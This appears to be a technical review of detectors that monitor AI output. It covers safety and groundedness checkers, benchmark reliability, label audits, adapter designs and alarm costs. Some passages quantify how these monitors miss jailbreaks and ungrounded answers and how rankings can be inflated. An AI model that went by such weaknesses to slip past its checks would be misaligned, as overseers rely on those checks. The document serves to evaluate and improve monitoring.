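Safety models have the same weakness. *UniGuard*, from October 2026, compares them on agent traces, which are records of the steps an AI agent takes and the tools it uses, and on two tests of whether behaviour breaks a written policy. The figures are F1 scores for detecting unsafe cases:

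| Model | Main training format | Agent traces | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | Written policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompts and responses | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Prompts and responses | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| AgentDoG-4B | Agent traces | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None specific | 61.9 | 63.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | None specific | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
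| UniGuard-0.6B | Five formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

PolicyGuard-4B had the highest score on PolicyGuardBench and the lowest on agent traces. The two general models' F1 never fell below 60, but a model can score that high by flagging nearly everything. If half the traces were unsafe, flagging every trace would give an F1 of 67.

The trained models' confidence was also unreliable. PolicyGuard-4B's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 15 points on PolicyGuardBench and 45 points on agent traces. An operator who sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss many errors when the input format is unfamiliar to the model.

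UniGuard fixed much of this with little data. It rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, such as a conversation or an agent trace, and trained Qwen3Guard 0.6B to represent all versions of a case similarly. This raised the model's average F1 on the three tests by 45 points and changed its average on ordinary prompts and responses by only 0.35. Without the training on similar representations, the score on agent traces was 42.6 instead of 66.4. The same method might work for groundedness, with one claim and document presented as a summary, a chat reply and a report, but UniGuard's tests cover only safety.

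Input format also affects how accurately checkers judge groundedness. HHEM's balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose by 14 points when Tamber and colleagues gave it single claims instead of whole summaries. An operator can often avoid losing accuracy because of format by using ordinary software to split answers into sentences and present them in the format the checker was trained on. If the inputs are too varied for that, a prompted general model is likely to lose the least accuracy.

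## How far the benchmark rankings can be trusted

Many of the leading checkers are only a point or two apart. On LLM-AggreFact, chance could produce a gap of half a point, but usually not one of two points. Labelling errors, the choice of threshold and the method of averaging can also change the order of checkers this close together.

### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the claims a checker might face, and another sample would give a slightly different score. The effect is largest in small datasets such as QAGS-CNN/DM, where Granite Guardian 8B had an AUC of 0.890 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had 0.882. According to Padhi and colleagues, this dataset has 122 inconsistent news summaries and 113 consistent ones. For an AUC of A measured on m unsupported and n supported items, a common approximation of the standard error is

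SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates how often two random unsupported items both score above the same supported item. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) estimates how often one unsupported item scores above two supported ones. With A = 0.88, Q₁ is 0.7857, Q₂ is 0.8238 and A² is 0.7744, so

SE² = [0.106 + 121 × 0.0113 + 112 × 0.0494] / 13,786 = 0.00051

SE = 0.023

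If the two detectors had been tested on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.023, or 0.032. Granite Guardian's lead of 0.008 is a quarter of that, so it could easily be due to chance.

Both detectors judged the same 235 summaries, however, and a summary that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A paired test takes this into account. If the two AUCs have a correlation of r across repeated samples, the standard error of the difference shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r):

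| Correlation r | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

A lead of 0.008 would be significant only if the correlation between the two models' results were about 0.98, which is implausible for models with different training. With a correlation of 0.5, confirming a lead this small would take about 7,200 summaries.

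The specialised checker's lead on XSum summaries is more secure. On MNBM, its lead of 0.098 is more than five standard errors, even in an unpaired comparison. On QAGS-XSum, its lead of 0.071 is just over two standard errors. The gap of 0.019 in the mean over nine datasets has a standard error of about 0.007, so it is probably not due to chance either. These calculations treat every item as independent, which is too optimistic. For example, SummEval's 1,600 summaries cover only 100 articles.

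The same reasoning applies to balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact. Based on the class sizes in *MiniCheck*, the standard error of a good checker's mean over the ten original datasets is about 0.6 points. Nearly half of the variance comes from AggreFact-CNN and WiCE, which contain only 7 percent of the claims, because each has few claims in one of its classes. To be told apart reliably, two checkers must differ by about 1.6 points if their results are treated as independent, or 1.1 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. That correlation is realistic because the shared errors of Jev and GPT-6 Astra imply roughly the same value.

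By this standard, GPT-4's 0.6-point lead over MiniCheck-FT5 in 2024 was within the noise. The two-point gap between the best decision model and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B in November 2026 is probably real on these datasets.

The rankings are less certain to hold for an operator with another kind of text. Across the ten datasets, the difference between GPT-4 and MiniCheck-FT5 had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. A mean gap of one or two points is therefore weak evidence of which checker would do better on an eleventh dataset.

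### Wrong and ambiguous labels

A larger test set reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct wrong labels. If a share e of the labels in each of two equally large classes is wrong at random, a checker with true balanced accuracy b will measure

b − e(2b − 1)

If 6 percent of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a checker that is right 80 percent of the time scores 76.4 percent. Unless the wrong labels match some checkers' errors more often than others', every gap between checkers shrinks by the same factor, 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels. A two-point gap becomes 1.76 points, and the ranking stays the same. Four groups have looked for wrong labels, all by having people review cases where a language model's answer differed from the dataset's label.

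*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński et al., 2023) examines AggreFact, the source of two LLM-AggreFact datasets. An annotator checked GPT-4's explanations for the 101 summaries that it had called inconsistent and the dataset had labelled consistent, and found that 80 identified a real inconsistency. The paper concludes that at least 6 percent of the samples are mislabelled. This is a minimum because the check did not cover summaries that GPT-4 had accepted and the dataset had rejected. All 80 cases had counted as mistakes by GPT-4, which at the time trailed DAE, a small specialised checker, by 2.4 points on AggreFact.

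In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) sampled 160 examples from each of four TRUE datasets. Four language models, each with four prompts, relabelled them. Where the models' combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing the verdict or the label.

| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Estimated minimum for the full dataset |
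|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| MNBM | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| VitaminC | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The MNBM result matters because more than half of the specialised Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's lead over the broader Granite Guardian comes from that dataset. Only about a tenth of its summaries are labelled "consistent", so it may have more wrong labels than consistent summaries. Nobody has rescored the two detectors on corrected labels, but the effect could be large. Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's AUC across the four datasets from 0.81 to 0.93 and moved it from third to first among nine models. A DeBERTa model fell from second to eighth. It had been trained on other examples from the same datasets, so it had probably learned some of the original annotators' mistakes.

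*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest audit, with claims from all 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets and three others. A language model first discarded claims that nobody could verify out of context, about 42 percent of the total. Balancing the two labels then left 1,749 claims. Four large models checked each claim, and three automated judges assessed the reasoning behind any verdict that contradicted the label. If all three approved the reasoning, two of the paper's authors reviewed the case, at about four minutes each.

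Of the 344 claims that Seo and colleagues reviewed, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong in 68. The mislabelled and ambiguous claims make up about 16 percent of the 1,749 in the sample. In one ambiguous case, a football report uses "United" where the summary uses "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. The report supports the summary only if the reader may use knowledge of the nickname. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16 percent to the full datasets, because they filtered and balanced their sample and did not inspect every claim.

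They corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous claims and ranked nine models again by macro F1. These are the first six:

| Model | Original labels | Rank | Corrected set | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| Llama 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
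| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

The specialised checker's fall from second to fifth overstates the change in its relative performance. With about 1,600 claims, each score has a standard error of roughly one point, so third to sixth place on the corrected set are nearly tied. The change relative to o1 is clearer, as o1 went from 0.7 points behind the specialised checker to 4.2 points ahead.

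The method of selection probably exaggerates even that change. A claim could be relabelled or removed only if at least one of four large models had disagreed with its original label, so the corrections favour models that tend to give the same answers as those four. Seo and colleagues left the four out of the ranking to limit this bias, but o1 is closely related to one of them, o3-mini. On the ambiguous claims, o1 scored 9.4 against the original labels and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 30.9, so removing those claims helped o1 more.

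Part of the specialised checker's deficit also comes from the harder datasets. On the corrected LLM-AggreFact claims alone, it scored 82.0, and o1 with worked examples in its prompt scored 85.4. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other complex formats, the checker scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. The lower rank therefore matters less to an operator who checks ordinary prose.

AggreFact-CNN had the most doubtful labels in this audit. Of the 47 sampled claims labelled unsupported, at least 15 were in fact supported. If the same share of unsupported labels were wrong across the whole dataset, a perfect checker would score only about 84.

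### Whether reviewers lean towards a model's reasons

The reviewers in the most recent audit had the most information about the models' verdicts. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the 235 summaries in QAGS-CNN/DM and the 1,600 in SummEval. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first hallucinated passage it found. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 41 summaries in the first dataset and 242 in the second. Two of the paper's authors reviewed all 41 and the first 100 of the 242.

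They overturned 22 of the 41 labels and 78 of the 100. The models' accuracy rose accordingly:

| Dataset | Model | Original labels | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM | GPT-5 mini | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| QAGS-CNN/DM | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 96.2% |
| SummEval | GPT-5 mini | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| SummEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% | 90.7% |

The SummEval figures after review are estimates that assume the 142 unreviewed cases would have had similar results to the first 100. On QAGS-CNN/DM, the review changed 9 percent of the labels, which widened Gemini's lead from 1.7 to 6.0 points. Granite Guardian's 0.008 lead over Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was on the same dataset, so the label changes are another reason to ignore that lead.

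The reviewers worked separately at first, but each saw the original label and both models' reasons. They had no previous experience with hallucination research and used their own definitions of the term. If they still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote among the original label, the two models and the two reviewers decided the outcome. Because the reviewers were split in these cases, any answer the two models agreed on always had a majority.

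People may accept a fluent explanation without checking it carefully, particularly when the alternative is rereading a whole article. The four audits offer a rough comparison:

| Audit | Disagreements reviewed | Label judged wrong | Reviewers saw the model's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | 101 | 79% | Yes |
| Atasoy and colleagues, SummEval | 100 | 78% | Yes |
| Atasoy and colleagues, QAGS-CNN/DM | 41 | 54% | Yes |
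| Nahum and colleagues | about 182 | 46% | No |
| Seo and colleagues | 344 | 34%, and 46% ambiguous | Yes |

The blind reviewers sided with the models less often than reviewers did in the audits by Laban and Atasoy, which fits the worry. But the audits used different models and datasets, and two of the four models in the blind audit were small. Seo and colleagues also showed reviewers the reasoning and let them call a case ambiguous, which they did more often than they chose any other option.

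A reason is also legitimate evidence when it points to an error, because the reviewer can look up the passage. But Laban and colleagues note that no explanation can show that a summary has no errors. The reviewers' decisions in the 2026 audit fit this distinction. They agreed with the models in 43 of the 44 cases where both models reported a hallucination in a summary labelled as having none, but in only 27 of the 40 where both accepted a summary labelled as containing one. The 43 could all be real errors, or the quoted passages could have swayed the reviewers.

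A better audit would show reviewers the reasons for a random half of the disagreements and withhold them for the rest. It would also include cases where the models and the label agree, because all four audits left most of those unchecked, and reviewing only the cases where a model disagrees with the label can raise that model's score but not lower it.

I would give the most weight to the blind audit, which still found that between 6 and 21 percent of the sampled labels were wrong.

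### Test data in training data

A checker can also score too high because its training data included the test claims. Anyone can obtain LLM-AggreFact, and the Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B page on Hugging Face includes code for downloading the benchmark's 29,000 test claims. Web data collected after 2024 to train a general model may therefore include the claims and their labels.

Training and test data can also overlap without anyone copying the benchmark, because researchers reuse datasets. AggreFact combines nine older collections, including FRANK, SummEval and the sources of MNBM and QAGS, and all four are also in TRUE. A developer who trains a model on TRUE and tests it on LLM-AggreFact could therefore unknowingly test it on summaries it was trained on.

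Developers give different amounts of information about this:

- Tang and colleagues describe their training data in detail. About 400 of the claims for MiniCheck's synthetic documents came from Wikipedia collections, one of them the source of WiCE. This doesn't seem to have helped, as MiniCheck-FT5 scored 3.3 points higher on WiCE without the examples built from those claims.
- For Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a page on Ollama, a library of downloadable models, describes LLM-AggreFact as "unseen by our models during training". Outsiders cannot confirm this.
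- Padhi and colleagues say they gave priority to public test sets that differ from Granite Guardian's training data. In their harm tests, they did not consider whether competing models had trained on the test items. They report no overlap check for the groundedness tests.
- Developers of large general models seldom publish enough to rule out overlap.

Wrong labels could help show whether a model has memorised a dataset. Nahum and colleagues point out that such a model would tend to repeat the dataset's errors instead of finding them. A checker that agrees with known wrong labels unusually often may therefore have memorised them. The large models often disagreed with the labels, which suggests that they had not simply memorised them, though partial overlap between their training data and the benchmark could still raise their scores.

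The safest precaution is a private test set from the operator's own application, which no developer has seen.

### Averages and thresholds

LLM-AggreFact's ranking depends on giving each dataset equal weight. The *MiniCheck* results can be averaged in other reasonable ways:

| Method | GPT-4 | MiniCheck-FT5 | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of ten datasets | 75.3 | 74.7 | 74.1 | 73.4 |
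| Plain mean without WiCE | 74.7 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 73.1 |
| Datasets weighted by number of claims | 73.3 | 73.1 | 72.3 | 72.5 |

Leaving out WiCE puts MiniCheck-FT5 ahead of GPT-4. A good argument for leaving it out is that it is the only one of the ten datasets with claims written by people, and most operators want to check a model's output. Weighting the datasets by size puts Mistral Large ahead of Claude 3 Opus and reduces the range of the four scores from 1.9 points to 1.0. But it gives ExpertQA, where every checker does badly, more than a quarter of the total weight. RAGTruth, if included, would have 56 percent. Equal weighting is a sensible compromise, but a ranking that changes under another sensible method is not a sound basis for choosing between two checkers.

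The fixed threshold of 0.5 also affects the rankings. SummaC-CV scores 5.8 points below SummaC-ZS, a simpler checker from the same developers, at that threshold, but 0.9 points above it when both have a threshold tuned for each dataset. Among the MiniCheck models, the RoBERTa version leads the DeBERTa version by 0.1 points before tuning and trails it by 0.1 afterwards. Tuning also brings MiniCheck-FT5 within 0.2 points of GPT-4.

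Prompted models that return only a label have no threshold to tune, but changing their prompts has a similar effect. The leaderboard tests them without worked examples. Seo and colleagues wrote nine examples and gave them to 12 general models, and all but one improved. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 78.1 to 84.8 on the corrected set, moving from three points below Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B to almost four above. An operator who plans to use worked examples should expect a general model to do better than its leaderboard score suggests.

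### The age of the leaderboard

The public leaderboard has entries from 2026, including the decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's copy from mid-November. The material around it is much older. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers promise active maintenance on its page, but the newest models they discuss there are Llama 3.1, Mistral Large 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. The page has no results for current general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. lytang's collection lists the dataset as last updated on December 20, 2024. In June 2026, Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* still advertised first place with a score of 77.4.

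Developers can add a model by running the maintainers' test code themselves and submitting the result. Because the test labels are public, a developer could try several versions and submit only the best. If five versions were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 0.6 points too high on average. Related versions make many of the same errors, so the effect would usually be smaller, but it could still change the order of two entries with close scores.

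The available evidence on current frontier models comes from outside tests on parts of the benchmark, such as the 495 development claims used to test GPT-6 Astra. Those samples are too small to show whether a model scores within a point or two of the leaders. Full results would be cheap to obtain, since a run on all 29,320 test claims would cost about $260 at Astra's October price.

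## Choosing detectors when many risks must be covered

Memory, running costs, false alarms and the harm from a missed error usually matter more than a gap of a point or two on a groundedness benchmark when an operator is choosing a set of detectors to cover ten risks.

There are five main designs. The memory figures below assume two bytes per parameter and models with 8 billion parameters, unless the table names a smaller one:

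| Design | Memory for ten risks | Work needed to add an eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| One broad risk model | 16 GB | Write a definition and test it |
| A separate specialist for each risk | 160 GB | Train and host another model |
| A broad model plus MiniCheck-FT5 for groundedness | 17.5 GB | Write a definition and test it |
| A shared base with one adapter per risk | about 21 GB | Train another adapter |
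| A small filter in front of a hosted large model | under 1 GB | Rewrite the prompt and perhaps retrain the filter |

Separate specialists can be smaller than this. Ten specialists the size of MiniCheck-FT5 would need about 15 GB, slightly less than one broad model. Their main drawback is the work of building and maintaining ten training sets.

### One base model with many adapters

The usual kind of adapter is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each of the model's weight matrices W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts that training adjusts:

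W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent as many. Software can keep one copy of W in memory and switch between many adapters.

Training a new adapter cannot make the existing ones worse, but the adapters also cannot benefit from learning related tasks together.

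IBM has published several sets of adapters. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes five for Granite 3.2 8B. One gives a hallucination risk for each sentence of an answer. Another checks, before the model answers, whether the retrieved documents contain enough information. This can prevent an ungrounded answer, which is better than catching it afterwards. IBM's *Granite RAG Library* later offered six adapters on a smaller base model, including one that flags documents likely to mislead the model.

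IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* combines broad and specialised safety checks in four adapters on one small base model. Guardian Core covers harm, jailbreaks, retrieval risks and faulty function calls. Of the other three, one detects factual errors, one corrects them, and one checks compliance with a written policy. The factuality adapter is designed for sources that contradict each other, which the usual definition of groundedness handles badly.

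An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. IBM's *Granite Core Library*, a set of adapters for other tasks, therefore includes separate versions for each of four Granite models. An operator who upgrades the base model has to replace and retest every adapter at the same time.

### IBM's separate factuality detector

IBM also offers a specialised checker as a full-size model, Granite Guardian 3.2 8B Factuality Detection. Featherless' *granite guardian 3.2 8b factuality detection* (2025) dates it to November 10, 2025. The model checks only whether an answer is factually correct according to the supplied context. IBM refers users to the main Granite Guardian for other risks.

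IBM reports an AUC of 0.86 on an internal dataset, which cannot be compared with the broad model's scores on TRUE or LLM-AggreFact. The published results therefore don't show that IBM found its broad model inadequate for this task.

The training data is another reason for caution. IBM started with questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the 14,017 training examples use original answers from the forum, and the other half use deliberately false answers written by the general model Mixtral. A detector could do well on such data by distinguishing Reddit users' prose from Mixtral's, without comparing either with the context. IBM also used Mixtral to correct answers that scored poorly against search results, which may have blurred the difference in style. An operator can check whether a detector relies on style by testing it on true and false answers from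 the same model.

### Activated LoRA

Ordinary adapters save memory but repeat a lot of computation. As a language model processes a text, it computes numbers called keys and values for every token and stores them for use when processing later tokens. An ordinary adapter changes the weights that produce these numbers, which makes the stored ones unusable, so six adapters checking the same conversation have to process it six times.

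Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, avoid this by switching the adapter on late. The operator's software places a short instruction after the text, and the adapter changes the weights only from that instruction onwards. For the keys, this gives:

K = X_before W_K, for tokens before the instruction

K = X_after (W_K + Δ_K), for the instruction and everything after it

X is the model's internal representation of the tokens, and Δ_K is the adapter's change to the key weights. The values are computed the same way. The keys and values for tokens before the instruction are identical to the base model's, so any adapter can reuse them.

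Suppose a conversation and its documents have 4,000 tokens, and six adapters each need 20 more for the instruction and verdict:

| Method | Tokens to process for six checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters | 24,120 |
| Activated adapters, text not yet processed | 4,120 |
| Activated adapters, text already processed by the same base model | 120 |

The bottom row applies only if the base model also wrote the answer. An operator who checks answers from a hosted model such as GPT-6 Astra cannot access its stored keys and values, so the first check must process the text. The other five checks can reuse the result, which still cuts the work almost sixfold.

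Activated adapters save more time on longer prompts. In Greenewald and colleagues' tests on seven small models, they were 2 to 7 times as fast as ordinary adapters on prompts of 250 tokens, and over 20 times as fast for most models on the longest prompts. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) report speed-ups of up to 58 times in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*. These are the developers' own figures for the adapter step. The whole system speeds up less because the base model still needs time to write its answer.

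The loss of accuracy is small on average. Across 28 combinations of task and model, the median difference between the two kinds of adapter was zero and the mean was 0.6 points in favour of ordinary LoRA. In jailbreak detection, however, the activated adapter caught 86.3 percent of attacks and the ordinary one 89.8 percent, with similar false alarm rates. About a third more attacks therefore got past the activated adapter, though Greenewald and colleagues consider this very little difference.

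A broad model could save computation in a similar way without any adapters. In Granite Guardian 4.1, IBM Research puts the criterion at the end of the prompt, after the conversation. Serving software that stores keys and values could therefore process the conversation once and test it against ten criteria. But every check would have to use the same text in the same order, and Granite Guardian's groundedness check normally leaves out the user's question. An operator who included the question to save computation would need to test whether this reduced accuracy. The same applies to activated adapters.

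### Luna-2

The company Galileo, which makes software for monitoring AI systems, built a commercial product on ordinary adapters. *Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared base model, usually with 3 billion parameters, and one adapter for each check. The prompt contains a question, such as whether the documents fully support the answer, and the model returns a single token. The score comes from the probabilities of "true" and "false", just as Granite Guardian's score comes from those of "yes" and "no".

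Galileo's own F1 scores put Luna-2 close to GPT-4.1, which judged each item three times with written reasoning:

| Check | GPT-4.1 | Luna-2 3B | Same base without an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Groundedness | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Choice of tools | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Tone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Personal data | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Galileo reports that a thousand typical checks cost $0.01 with Luna-2 and $3.60 with GPT-4.1. Each check took 0.15 seconds with Luna-2 and 3 seconds with GPT-4.1. A 100,000-token document takes 20 seconds on an A100 processor.

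The groundedness score is much weaker than it looks. The test set has about 4,400 supported answers and 600 unsupported ones, so a program that always returned "supported" would have an F1 of about 0.94. Goel and colleagues also trained the groundedness adapter on other base models, and on three of the seven bases it had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00, almost exactly what that program would score.

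If "supported" is the positive class, as the prompt suggests, the 3-billion-parameter Luna-2's precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.96 imply that it caught only about half of the unsupported answers and had a balanced accuracy a little over 70 percent. On the same assumption, the best base model, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, caught somewhat more than 60 percent of the unsupported answers. Luna-2 is good evidence that adapters are cheap to run, but these results don't establish that the adapters can replace a good groundedness checker.

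Adapters also need training data. Galileo used about 100,000 examples for groundedness and 30,000 for personal data, with some labels decided by a vote among large models. Galileo acknowledges in *Evals You Can Trust Without the Bill* that a small model without such training will do worse than a frontier judge on a customer's own domain.

Cisco has since bought Galileo, according to Splunk, which now sells evaluators of the same design. Splunk's *Eval-G1 evaluation models* advertises a tool that expands a few dozen expert labels into thousands of training examples. Customers then review the cases where the new evaluator disagrees with a large judge. This check is sensible but cannot reveal errors that both models make.

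### Filters and routing

Another way to save money is to run the expensive check only where it seems necessary. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, describes such a system, HaluGate. It works in three steps:

1. A small classifier examines the user's prompt and decides whether the answer needs a factual check. A question about Einstein's birth date does, and a request for a poem about autumn doesn't.
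2. If the answer needs checking and there are documents or tool results to compare it with, a second model marks the unsupported words.
3. An entailment model compares each marked passage with the source. It labels the passage as contradicted, unverifiable or supported, and discards the alarm if the passage is supported.

vLLM reports an efficiency gain of 72.2 percent from the classifier, in traffic where about 35 percent of prompts need no check. These two figures are hard to reconcile. At vLLM's median times, the classifier takes 12 milliseconds and the later steps take 64. Running the classifier on every prompt and the later steps on 65 percent of them averages 54 milliseconds, a saving of 16 percent. With 16,000-token documents, where detection takes 365 milliseconds, the saving is 32 percent. However slow the later steps are, skipping 35 percent of the checks cannot save more than 35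 percent of the time.

Accuracy is the bigger problem. On its own, the model in step 2 has an F1 of 59 percent and misses nearly half of the hallucinations. Step 3 can remove false alarms but cannot catch hallucinations that step 2 missed, so the complete system also misses nearly half.

The classifier also adds some misses. It classified 96.4 percent of its validation prompts correctly, but it does not examine the answer. For example, a request to write an advertisement from a product sheet may look creative, even though a wrong weight in the advertisement would still be an ungrounded claim.

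*HalluScan* also tests a router that estimates the risk of each query and chooses a detection method accordingly. The abstract reports that routing halves the cost and lowers AUC by 0.1 percent. But the detailed results show a larger loss, with an AUC of 0.85 for routing and 0.88 for the best single method. Routing cut the average time from 18.5 to 9.4 seconds.

With only 24 questions, neither figure is reliable. A more basic problem is that the router sends the riskiest fifth of queries to the slowest method, which had an AUC of 0.66, instead of the entailment method, which had 0.88. Using a slower method is only worthwhile if it performs better on the queries it receives.

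A router should also beat one that randomly sends the same share of cases to the large model. In Do Rosario and Atef's simulation, routing by the cheap model's confidence did no better than random routing. A buyer should ask the vendor for this comparison.

Some teams use a large judge only on a random sample, typically 1 to 5 percent of traffic, according to Splunk. This is a good way to estimate the error rate, but it leaves at least 95 percent of errors undetected.

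### The arithmetic of alarms

The numbers in this part are illustrative. Suppose 5 percent of claims are unsupported, and an operator can run a checker at either of two thresholds. At the first, it is right 80 percent of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. At the second, it catches 60 percent of the unsupported claims and flags 2 percent of the supported ones. For 1,000 claims:

| | First threshold | Second threshold |
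|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught, out of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Supported claims flagged, out of 950 | 190 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 17% | 61% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 79% |

The balanced accuracies are nearly equal, but a reviewer's work would be very different. At the first threshold, about five of every six alarms would be false, and many people would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

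False alarms also accumulate within an answer. If an answer contains twelve supported claims and the checker flags 5 percent of such claims, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

So the checker would flag 46 percent of fully supported answers. To lower that to 5 percent, it could flag only 0.43 percent of supported claims. Few published tests measure performance at such a low false-positive rate, and a detector may catch far fewer faults at that rate, as Granite Guardian did with harmful content.

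The same thing happens when an operator adds detectors for other risks. Six detectors that each flag 2 percent of acceptable answers would together flag

1 − 0.98⁶ = 0.11

or about 11 percent. Both calculations assume that false alarms are independent. In practice, a confusing document may cause several at once, so fewer answers would be affected. If the six detectors always raised false alarms on the same answers, the total would be only 2 percent. If they never did, it would be 12 percent.

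An operator who adds a specialised checker to a broad model also has to decide how to combine their groundedness verdicts. Suppose each catches 80 percent of unsupported claims and flags 20 percent of supported ones, again with independent errors:

| Rule | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either model does | 96% | 36% |
| Use the specialist's verdict alone | 80% | 20% |
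| Flag only if both models do | 64% | 4% |

Real checkers share many errors, so the differences are smaller. Using the specialist alone for groundedness is the simplest rule and saves one call to the broad model. Requiring both models to agree makes more sense where false alarms overwhelm reviewers.

### When a specialist pays for itself

For each risk, an operator can estimate what a detector costs per month:

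cost = n × [ f × m × H + (1 − f) × a × C + r ] + K

Here n is the number of answers, f is the share of answers with the fault, m is the miss rate, and H is the harm from one missed fault in dollars. The false alarm rate is a, and each false alarm costs C. Running the detector costs r per answer, plus K for hosting and upkeep. Adding up the results for all risks gives the cost of a set of detectors.

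Two invented services each produce 100,000 answers a month, of which 2 percent are ungrounded. The first gives pharmacists information about medicines, and a missed error costs $50 on average. The second answers employees' questions about holiday rules, and a missed error costs $5. In both, a false alarm costs $1 of a reviewer's time. Each service already runs a broad model and could add a groundedness specialist for $1,500 a month, including all running costs. The specialist's balanced accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the broad model's, which is about the gap between the best-known specialist and Granite Guardian 4.1.

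| | Broad model alone | With the specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 25% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 12% |
| Missed errors per month | 500 | 400 |
| False alarms per month | 9,800 | 11,760 |
| Added cost of the specialist | – | $1,500 |
| Total for the medicines service | $34,800 | $33,260 |
| Total for the holiday service | $12,300 | $15,260 |

The specialist saves the medicines service $1,540 a month and costs the holiday service $2,960 a month, even though it is equally accurate in both. It prevents 100 missed errors but adds $3,460 in costs from false alarms, hosting and upkeep, so it saves money only if a missed error costs more than $34.60. This break-even point is useful because many operators can judge whether an error costs well above or below $35, even though few can price one exactly.

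Before buying the specialist, the medicines service should try lowering the broad model's threshold. If that also reduced the miss rate to 20 percent and raised the false alarm rate to no more than 13 percent, the broad model would cost at most $32,740, less than the specialist. For a fair comparison, each detector should use the threshold that minimises its own total cost.

Cheaper handling of alarms can also change the choice of detector. IBM's correction adapter rewrites answers that contain errors, which could replace some human review. If this reduced the cost of a false alarm to 5 cents, the specialist detector would save the medicines service about $3,400 a month instead of $1,540. But the adapter could also introduce errors into correct answers, and C should include the cost of those errors.

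### A test on one's own traffic

Vendors' figures can narrow the list of candidates, but the miss rates and false alarm rates in this calculation should come from the operator's own traffic. A suitable test has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent answers together with their prompts and documents. Add extra examples of rare risks such as jailbreaks, and keep them separate when estimating how often each risk occurs.
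2. Have people label every item for each risk, without seeing any detector's verdict. Let them mark a case as ambiguous.
3. Use half of the sample to set each detector's threshold so that all candidates for a given risk have the same false alarm rate, for example 2 percent.
4. Use the other half to measure how many faults each detector misses, and report the result for each risk separately.

Detectors that return only a label have no threshold to adjust, so the operator should compare their total costs under the formula instead.

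The sample has to be fairly large. If 2 percent of answers are ungrounded, 5,000 answers contain only about 100 ungrounded ones. A miss rate of 20 percent measured on all 100 would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The false alarm rate is easier to measure, but even with 1,000 acceptable answers, if the measured rate is 2 percent, the true rate could be from about 1 to 3 percent.

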